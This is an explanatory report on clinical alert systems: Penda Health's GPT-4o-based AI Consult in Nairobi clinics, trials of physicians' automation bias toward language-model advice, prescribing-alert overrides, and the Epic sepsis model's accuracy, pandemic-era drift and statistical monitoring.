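Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, used an assistant called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safety net. The clinician does the work, while the software checks the record in the background and interrupts only for serious problems. Managers could see which clinicians had left a safety warning unresolved and coach them.

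Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. They treat everything from coughs to chest pain. In 2024 Penda gave them a button to request feedback from a language model. They used it in only about 60% of visits, so in January 2025 Penda introduced a version that runs automatically.

### One visit

Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with a cough:

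1. The clinical officer types the complaint and vital signs. When she moves to the next field, the record system sends what she has written to GPT-4o, along with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. An answer comes back in under three seconds on average.
2. She forgot the child's temperature. Penda treats missing vital signs as a critical gap, so a red pop-up appears, and she must view and acknowledge it before she can continue. She takes the temperature and enters it, and the next check returns a green tick.
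3. Her notes on the child's history are thin, so a yellow bell appears. She can open it or ignore it.
4. She diagnoses a cold but prescribes an antibiotic. A second red pop-up advises against the drug.
5. She acknowledges the alert and decides what to do. If she deletes the antibiotic, the software checks the record again. If she keeps it, the child still gets it.

A red alert therefore obliges the clinician to look, but not to change anything or ask a supervisor, as Allegheny's hotline workers had to.

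Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert.

Yellow alerts can matter too. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, could have ignored a yellow alert about his heart rate without opening it. Instead, the alert prompted Njeri to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect.

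### Half the clinicians in each clinic

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study compared 57 clinicians who had the tool with 49 who did not. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but the visits in their two groups add up to 39,579.

OpenAI selected 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to grade the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The graders did not know that the study involved an AI tool. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. The table covers the main period, from March onwards, and its last two columns are calculated from the study's figures.

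| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors | Uncertainty range | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 57% | 49% |

Graders found a treatment error in about half of the visits even when clinicians had the tool. They judged care from the clinicians' notes, and by the end of the study clinicians with AI Consult wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with about 490 for the others. Part of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Longer notes can't explain all of it, because graders also found fewer wrong medicines. Two graders of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (agreement was 0.22 to 0.29, where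 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The extra checking took time. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes per visit with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, which matters in a clinic with a full waiting room.

Eight days after the visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they felt. Among those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not respond. The answers also may not reflect the quality of care well, since patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% compared with 12.3%). They may have been satisfied because they got the medicine they wanted.

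OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and sells the model. Random assignment and blinded grading limit how much this conflict of interest could have affected the results, but they don't replace an independent trial.

### Visits left in red

To see whether clinicians acted on serious warnings, Penda's managers tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the record came back red. They could also calculate it for clinicians without the tool, because AI Consult ran silently during those visits.

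At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing the warnings to clinicians made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound, so it looked for the cause in the clinics. The system had slowed down as more clinicians used it, so advice arrived too late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicine.

Engineers made the software faster, and coaches asked clinicians to write notes during the visit. From March, respected colleagues in each clinic gave weekly feedback, and managers sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who could not. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. The faster software and the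 coaching came too close together to separate their effects.

The rate at which alerts stay red reflects clinicians' behaviour as well as the software's performance. An alert may stay red because it didn't appear, because the clinician didn't read it, or because the clinician read it and disagreed, rightly or wrongly. Comparison with the silent group, whose clinicians don't see the alerts, helps narrow down the cause. If the rate rises in both groups, the model, its instructions or the mix of patients has probably changed. If it rises only among clinicians who see the alerts, they have probably stopped responding to them.

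An average can also fail to show which clinicians most need attention. By the end of the study, the most responsive tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, but the share of visits left in red by the least responsive had started to rise again.

Penda should not aim for zero visits left red. The physician graders found no meaningful treatment error in 32% of the visits left red for treatment, and found one in 34% of those that ended green. Clinicians who regularly see their own ranking also have a reason to make the red disappear, for instance by typing whatever clears it. The measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% when the language model GPT-4.1 graded the notes, but 12.7% when physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may have learned to write notes that language models rate highly.

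The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. This result is more encouraging, but the same doubt applies, because clinicians may have learned either to avoid common mistakes or to write notes that avoid red alerts. Even after the fall, red alerts were far more frequent than the prompts in the German breast screening study.

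Two deaths show why a clinic should also record whether each alert reached the screen. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician who did not have the tool. The system generated red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs but did not display them. The other patient, an infant with low oxygen, saw a clinician who had the tool, and red alerts recommended giving oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the study, when red alerts did not reliably appear and the system did not yet record acknowledgements.

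### A trial with patients' outcomes

Independent researchers had a larger role in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Their trial began on 22 April 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and the health nonprofit PATH sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

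The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher.

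WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although slightly more patients in the AI group had a treatment failure. Both can be true because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. The decrease appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that the tool helped patients.

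The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures but not a modest drop. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The comparison may also have understated the benefit. The trial started at the same company four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the group without AI had probably already used the tool and learned from it.

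The trial's panel of six Kenyan family physicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans more highly when clinicians had the tool. The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, judging both the advice and what the clinicians did with it. It considered 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified | Not justified |
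|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

By this count, clinicians wrongly ignored red alerts far more often than they wrongly obeyed them. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. The panel may have been too strict about partial compliance, since its members read the record afterwards and had not met the patient. But strictness is unlikely to explain all 701 unjustified responses in the last two rows.

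### Older warnings that clinicians override

Prescribing software has long warned clinicians about allergies, excessive doses and dangerous drug combinations. These warnings usually follow fixed rules, and they are often irrelevant because the rules leave out details of the case. Staff who see many irrelevant warnings may stop paying attention to them, a problem known as alert fatigue.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Clinicians in those studies overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of warnings, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

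| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63% to 100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56% to 96% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 97% | 44% to 89% |

A common reason for overriding an allergy warning was that the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. The share of overrides that were appropriate varied most for interaction warnings. In the five studies that examined harm from drugs, inappropriate overrides were associated with more harm.

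*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, an evaluation at a large teaching hospital, shows how a rule can generate pointless work. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the system classed as very severe, and pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Almost half of the warnings concerned the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner, so correcting one rule might have removed thousands of interruptions. At another hospital, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen medicines whose warnings staff often overrode.

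Hospitals have tried to reduce alert fatigue by cutting the number of warnings. A children's hospital in Tennessee cut interruptions by 40% by suppressing some interaction warnings and using patients' records to filter others, according to *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*. Fewer interruptions are a benefit, but they don't show that fewer children were harmed.

Another approach is to sort warnings into tiers by severity, as AI Consult does. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a specialist hospital's system intercepted 96.9% of problem prescriptions at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1% at the reminder level. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals, in which clinicians accepted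 all of the most severe interaction warnings at the hospital that used tiers and 34% of them at the one that did not.

Tiered alerts can work partly because clinicians can't easily bypass the top tier, so high acceptance doesn't prove that they agreed with the warning. The 1% figure for reminders is also a concern for Penda, because its yellow alerts are optional too. A clinic that moves an alert down a tier to reduce interruptions may in effect be switching it off.

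### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Getting clinicians to follow more alerts helps only if they can still reject bad ones. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training gives them that ability. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically.

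Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which advice each participant had received, scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

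Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (uncertainty range 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group given sound advice and 76.1% in the group given some wrong advice.

Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, wrong advice cut the share of correct first-choice diagnoses in the other three from about 90% to 62%. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

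As in the mammogram experiment with radiologists, part of the gap is the lost benefit of good advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Advice that is wrong half the time is also far worse than what Penda's panel found. A physician with a real patient can also ask another question or repeat an examination.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough, but the training may still have helped. There was no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have done worse. Any such course can teach physicians that language models make mistakes, but it probably can't tell them which answers are wrong. To spot a wrong answer, they need medical knowledge, time and a reason to look again.

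Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried to supply the reason. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a range of 1.4 to 13.9.

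This supports warnings about specific cases, although the design can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. Other language models may also be better at spotting errors that researchers planted than errors they would make themselves. Both groups in the second trial received wrong advice, so that trial did not measure the harm again. No independent replication of the first trial appears to have been published.

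Unlike the advice in these trials, AI Consult comments on a diagnosis only after the clinician has entered one, much like the safety net in German breast screening. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The delay only partly protects clinicians' judgement, because AI Consult's earlier comments on the patient's history may influence the diagnosis they enter.

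### Ignored and obeyed in the same clinic

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu et al., 2026), an earlier review of Penda's tool, found signs of both problems. It covers 1,469 records from July to September 2024, when clinicians still had to request feedback. Clinicians left their notes unchanged after 62% of consultations with the tool. Yet of the 115 recommendations that the reviewing physicians judged actively harmful, 67 (58%) appeared in the final notes. By one measure the tool did more good than harm, because it led clinicians to remove a risk from their first notes in 118 visits.

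These findings are compatible because clinicians ignore and follow advice for different reasons. A clinician who feels sure about a routine case, or whose patient has already left, has little reason to read the advice. The same clinician may accept a wrong suggestion about an unfamiliar illness because they can't recognize the error. Penda's record system also lets clinicians copy advice directly into the notes.

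As with the bail judges, an overall override rate cannot separate overrides of right alerts from overrides of wrong ones. Suppose two clinics each receive 100 red alerts, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. The first overrides 40 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones, and the second overrides 33 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. Both override 42 alerts, but staff at the first clinic are much worse at telling good advice from bad.

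To see the difference, a clinic needs independent physicians to judge the advice first. It can then calculate how often clinicians ignore sound advice and how often they follow harmful advice. The second rate is harder to measure because harmful advice is less common. At the 4% rate in the Kenyan trial, reviewing 1,000 red alerts would find about 42 examples of harmful advice. If clinicians followed half of them, the true share could be from about 35% to 65%.

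Even when a harmful recommendation from AI Consult appears in the clinician's notes, it may not have caused the mistake, since the clinician might have planned the same treatment anyway. Penda can check this using silent mode, which hides the advice from clinicians. If the wrongly recommended treatment appears in the notes just as often in silent mode, the advice is probably not the cause.

*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* recommends tracking response times, reasons for overrides and later safety problems as well as the override rate. These records help explain why clinicians ignore alerts. If a clinician closes an alert within a second, the remedy may be a better threshold or some coaching, but if they read it and reject it with a good reason, the model's instructions may be wrong.

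Coaching can improve one rate while making the other worse. If managers praise clinicians only for clearing red alerts, clinicians may follow more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Penda could also reward justified refusals. It could test its staff on practice cases that include wrong advice, as the researchers did in Pakistan, and should repeat the test whenever it replaces GPT-4o with one of the much stronger models now available.

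## A sepsis alert whose performance changed after launch

Drift can change how an alert behaves even if the software stays the same. This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which the University of Michigan's hospital switched off in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning before a patient deteriorates. The US company Epic Systems includes a sepsis prediction model in its patient-record software, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. The university alerted staff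 at a score of 6 or more.

### Weak before the pandemic

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

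Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. An alert might have helped the other 183, or one in every 38 patients flagged, with or without sepsis.

The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Malcom explains in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of the federal health agencies and excluded scores from after the clinician intervened.

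### The nurses who noticed

In spring 2020, hospitals cancelled routine operations and filled up with COVID-19 patients. Nurses at Michigan said they were getting more sepsis alerts than they could handle. The hospital's clinical AI governance committee, chaired by Karandeep Singh, a co-author of the 2021 study, had the authority to act on their reports. It switched the alerts off three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient. Published accounts do not mention any automatic monitor that flagged the problem.

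In the 2021 letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy, Singh and colleagues argue that the model raised false alarms because the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They call this dataset shift, another name for drift.

*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later counted the alerts the model would have generated at Michigan and three other health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day.

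| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the number of alerts. The study did not measure accuracy, so it is less clear whether the extra alerts were false. If the only change had been that hospitals sent home patients who never triggered alerts, the share of patients with an alert would have risen to about 14% by the third week. The other 410 alerts a day could have come from patients who were sicker, from COVID-19 fevers that looked like bacterial sepsis, or both.

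Switching off the alert could have been right even if it was still accurate. The pandemic made nurses' time much scarcer, so fewer alerts were worth checking. It may also have made each review less useful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infection. But the pause removed a warning for patients with ordinary sepsis, and nobody seems to have measured how much this harmed them. The harm was probably small, since only one in 38 flagged patients had a useful alert.

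Michigan later turned the alerts back on. It was using the original model again when it switched to a revised one in November 2024.

### Predictions made before anyone suspected sepsis

An early warning has to come before the doctor has recognised the problem. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024) tested whether sepsis predictions did so, using 77,582 Michigan hospital stays from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or lactate, a blood test used to check for severe illness, as signs that clinicians had recognised a possible case.

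| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sepsis-related order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

By the strictest measure, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that the model's scores partly reflected clinicians' own suspicions, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). For example, a doctor orders a blood culture because a patient looks septic, and the order raises the score. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

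The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's performance because it is based on each patient's highest score, and a longer stay gives more chances of a high score. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. But longer stays also give real alerts more chances to fire, since they fire the first time a score crosses the threshold.

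To evaluate a sepsis alert, a hospital needs to record the time of each score and each clinical order, and count only the scores that came early enough to help. A hospital that monitored only the AUC of 0.87 would have thought its alert was excellent.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

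The researchers tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis. This is a large improvement in the area where Kamran and colleagues found a weakness.

The alert is still wrong most of the time. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the patient has had a blood count, and the researchers had to leave out 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan for that reason.

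In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the north-eastern US. Its AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure is inflated because two-thirds of the visits were by patients sent home from the emergency department, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis.

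The paper reports that performance did not significantly worsen when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds when recognition is judged by orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, apart from a small fall under one definition of sepsis. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order, so the new model may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions.

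### What a hospital can watch

| Signal | What the hospital compares over time | When it is available | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Patients' ages, test results and missing values | At once | A change in what the same inputs mean |
| Alert volume | Alerts per day, or the share of patients flagged | At once | Worse accuracy at the same volume |
| Calibration | Predicted risk and the share of patients who develop sepsis | Once outcomes are known | Worse ranking of patients when the averages are still right |
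| Accuracy | Sensitivity, positive predictive value or AUC | Once outcomes are known | Small falls, and failures in small groups |

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to develop sepsis. The AUC does not measure calibration. If every patient's score doubled, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but far more patients would cross the alert threshold.

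A control chart is the simplest way to decide whether a change is more than ordinary variation. The hospital plots a figure each week and draws limits three standard deviations above and below the figure's usual average. Any point outside the limits needs an explanation.

The 24 hospitals together averaged 921 alerts a day in the eight weeks before their first COVID-19 case, with a standard deviation of about 42, which puts the upper limit at about 1,047. The total would have crossed that limit in the third week after the first case, about when Michigan's nurses forced action on the alert. A chart of the share of patients flagged would have crossed its limit of 10.3% two weeks earlier. By then the number of alerts had fallen slightly, and the share had risen only because the wards were emptying. The earlier signal would have shown that the patient population was changing, but not that the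 alert had become a burden. A single hospital's figures would also vary more than these totals do.

Control charts of this kind are slow to show small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds up the deviations instead:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + this week's figure − usual average − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. If alerts rose permanently by 60 a day, the ordinary chart would take about four months on average to signal. A CUSUM chart with an allowance of 21 (half the standard deviation) and an alarm at 211 (five times the standard deviation) would typically signal in about six weeks.

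### How long it takes to notice a fall in sensitivity

A hypothesis test asks whether a fall is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The hospital chooses how often it will accept a false alarm and how likely the test should be to detect a real fall of a given size. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the number of sepsis cases it needs is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

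Here p₀ is the usual sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one. In the 2026 validation, Michigan had 1,345 sepsis cases in four months, or about 336 a month, and the researchers set sensitivity at 60%. The table compares Michigan with a hypothetical smaller hospital with 20 cases a month.

| Sensitivity falls from 60% to | Cases needed | Time at Michigan | Time at the smaller hospital | Extra cases the alert misses meanwhile |
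|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38 | 3 to 4 days | 2 months | 8 |
| 50% | 151 | 2 weeks | 7.5 months | 15 |
| 55% | 600 | 8 weeks | 2.5 years | 30 |

The last column is the same for both hospitals because the test needs a fixed number of cases, however slowly they arrive. The column also shows that a small fall can do more damage than a large one before anyone can detect it.

These times are optimistic because they assume the hospital knows its usual sensitivity exactly. If it has to estimate that too, it needs about 305 cases from before the change and another 305 from after it to detect a fall from 60% to 50%. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A hospital that runs a separate test on each month's cases, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Cutting that chance to 5% would raise the number of cases needed from 151 to about 290.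 Michigan has that many in a month, but the smaller hospital would need more than a year to collect them.

Small hospitals could pool their cases if they use the same model. But each health system may have trained its own copy of the revised version, so a pooled figure could hide one hospital's failure, just as a pooled audit of AI interpreting can hide a failure in Burmese.

### Waiting for the outcome, and disagreeing about it

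The hospital can calculate sensitivity only once it knows who had sepsis. One source is billing codes, which arrive after discharge and vary with local habits. Finlayson and colleagues note that changes in payment have led hospitals to document more sepsis diagnoses. This increase could be mistaken for a change in the model when only the documentation has changed.

Automated definitions of sepsis are faster, but they give different results. Dutta and colleagues applied three common ones to the same visits and got sepsis rates of 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.9%. Measured against these definitions, the same scores had AUCs of 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89. A hospital that switched definitions halfway through its monitoring could see the AUC drop from 0.94 to 0.85 without any change in the patients or the alert.

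The definition used in the 2026 validation also requires a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected or treated would therefore not count as a missed case, even though the alert is meant to find such patients.

### When successful treatment makes a correct alert look false

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless somebody treats them early. The alert flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Staff respond quickly and prevent sepsis in 30 of the 60. (These numbers are invented.)

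| | If nobody acted on the alert | What the hospital later sees |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients with sepsis | 60 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Unflagged patients with sepsis | 40 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 15% |

The alert is as accurate as before, and 30 people have avoided sepsis because of it. But monitoring would show a sharp drop in its sensitivity, and the drop would be larger if staff responded more effectively.

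Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When the alert raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity differed from its true value by about 40%, and measured positive predictive value by about 65%. They warn that these errors could lead hospitals to change or abandon an alert that works.

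A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the alert for a random group of patients. This gives honest figures, but it is hard to justify once staff rely on the alert. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many outcomes the alert prevented and add them back:

corrected positive predictive value = observed value + (share of all patients spared ÷ share flagged)

In the example, that is 15% + (3% ÷ 20%) = 30%, the true figure. To estimate the share of patients spared, the hospital needs to know how well the treatment works and how much more often staff give it since the alert was introduced.

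The correction worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the truth. In a real hospital, it depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to isolate because sicker patients get more treatment. The correction also assumes that the alert changes care only when it fires. It handles one prediction per patient or visit, so it would need adapting for the Epic model, which makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

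Sepsis alerts can also look better than they are. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient becomes more likely to meet a definition of sepsis based on those orders. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their 2026 study. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably when the new version was introduced, which is reassuring, but all four systems had already been using the old version's alerts, which could have had the same effect. A hospital may not know whether its performance figures are too high or too low.

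### Tests with stated error rates

Much monitoring is still occasional and manual. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose replacing it with a planned series of hypothesis tests whose error rates the hospital states in advance:

1. Compare the inputs for recent patients with those from before launch. This needs no outcomes.
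2. Using patients whose outcomes are known, test whether the disease has become more or less common, or whether the same inputs now lead to different outcomes.
3. If something has changed, test whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount, τ.
4. If it has, look for the groups of patients in which it fell most, collect more outcomes for them, and recalibrate the model.

The third step tests M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ against M₀ − M₁ > τ, where M₀ is performance before launch, M₁ is performance now, and τ is the threshold for the drop in performance.

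The tolerance stops a hospital from reacting to trivial changes, but it also means the test needs more cases. In the sepsis example, a test for any fall in sensitivity needs 151 cases to detect a drop from 60% to 50%. If the hospital tolerates a fall of up to five percentage points, the test needs about 610 cases to show that the same drop exceeds the limit.

Dolin and colleagues suggest reducing the number of outcomes needed by having experts check the most informative patients, such as those about whom the model is least certain. The hospital could also replace the outcome with a measure that is available sooner, such as a laboratory result, although that measure may become less reliable over time.

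The stated error rates hold only if the tests' assumptions are true. The tests assume that patients within each period are independent and drawn from the same population, an assumption that a flu outbreak would violate. The input test also assumes that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed, and Dolin and colleagues admit that a hospital usually can't verify this. Tests on many inputs at once may also fail to detect real changes.

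For a sepsis alert, the proposal's most serious gap is that it does not account for the effect of treatment on outcomes. It leaves causal questions to later work, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could still wrongly flag the successful alert in the example above as failing. The 5% accounts for chance variation in the sample but not for systematic error in the outcomes. The paper sets out a research programme rather than a finished tool, and lists scarce outcomes and the search for affected groups as open problems.

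### How much performance models lose

Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, describe a study in which four models that predicted deaths in Maryland hospitals remained useful for over a year after training, then slowly declined. There was strong evidence that five models of risk in UK heart surgery got worse between 2012 and 2019. Seven models of acute kidney injury ranked patients about as well after nine years as at the start, but their predicted risks no longer matched actual outcomes. Adjusting the probabilities might have been enough to correct this.

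Dutta and colleagues found no drift in the revised sepsis model over five and a half months. The result is encouraging, but the test period was short, and clinicians could not see the scores, so the test did not capture any effect of the alert on treatment.

There is little evidence that the original Epic model got worse at ranking patients by sepsis risk after launch. Its AUC at Michigan was 0.63 in the study that ended before the pandemic and 0.62 in the one that ran to the end of 2020. The two study periods overlap, and combining all the months could hide a temporary fall in spring 2020. There is good evidence that the number of alerts changed after launch and that the model performed poorly from the start.

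Differences between hospitals may matter more than drift. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original model's performance varied across nine hospitals. For the revised version, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could have serious problems on the first day, so each hospital should run the alert silently on its own patients before launch.

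These studies show that researchers can detect change, usually in old records, but none shows that monitoring improves patients' care. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* found in a simulation with retinal photographs that effective detection tools exist, but recommended testing them on past shifts in a deployed product before using them live. At Michigan, monitoring by nurses led to a decision within weeks and spared staff many alerts, but there are no published results on what happened to patients.

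Evidence that the alert itself helps is also thin. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after the introduction of an alert based on the original model. But staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alert prevented no deaths.

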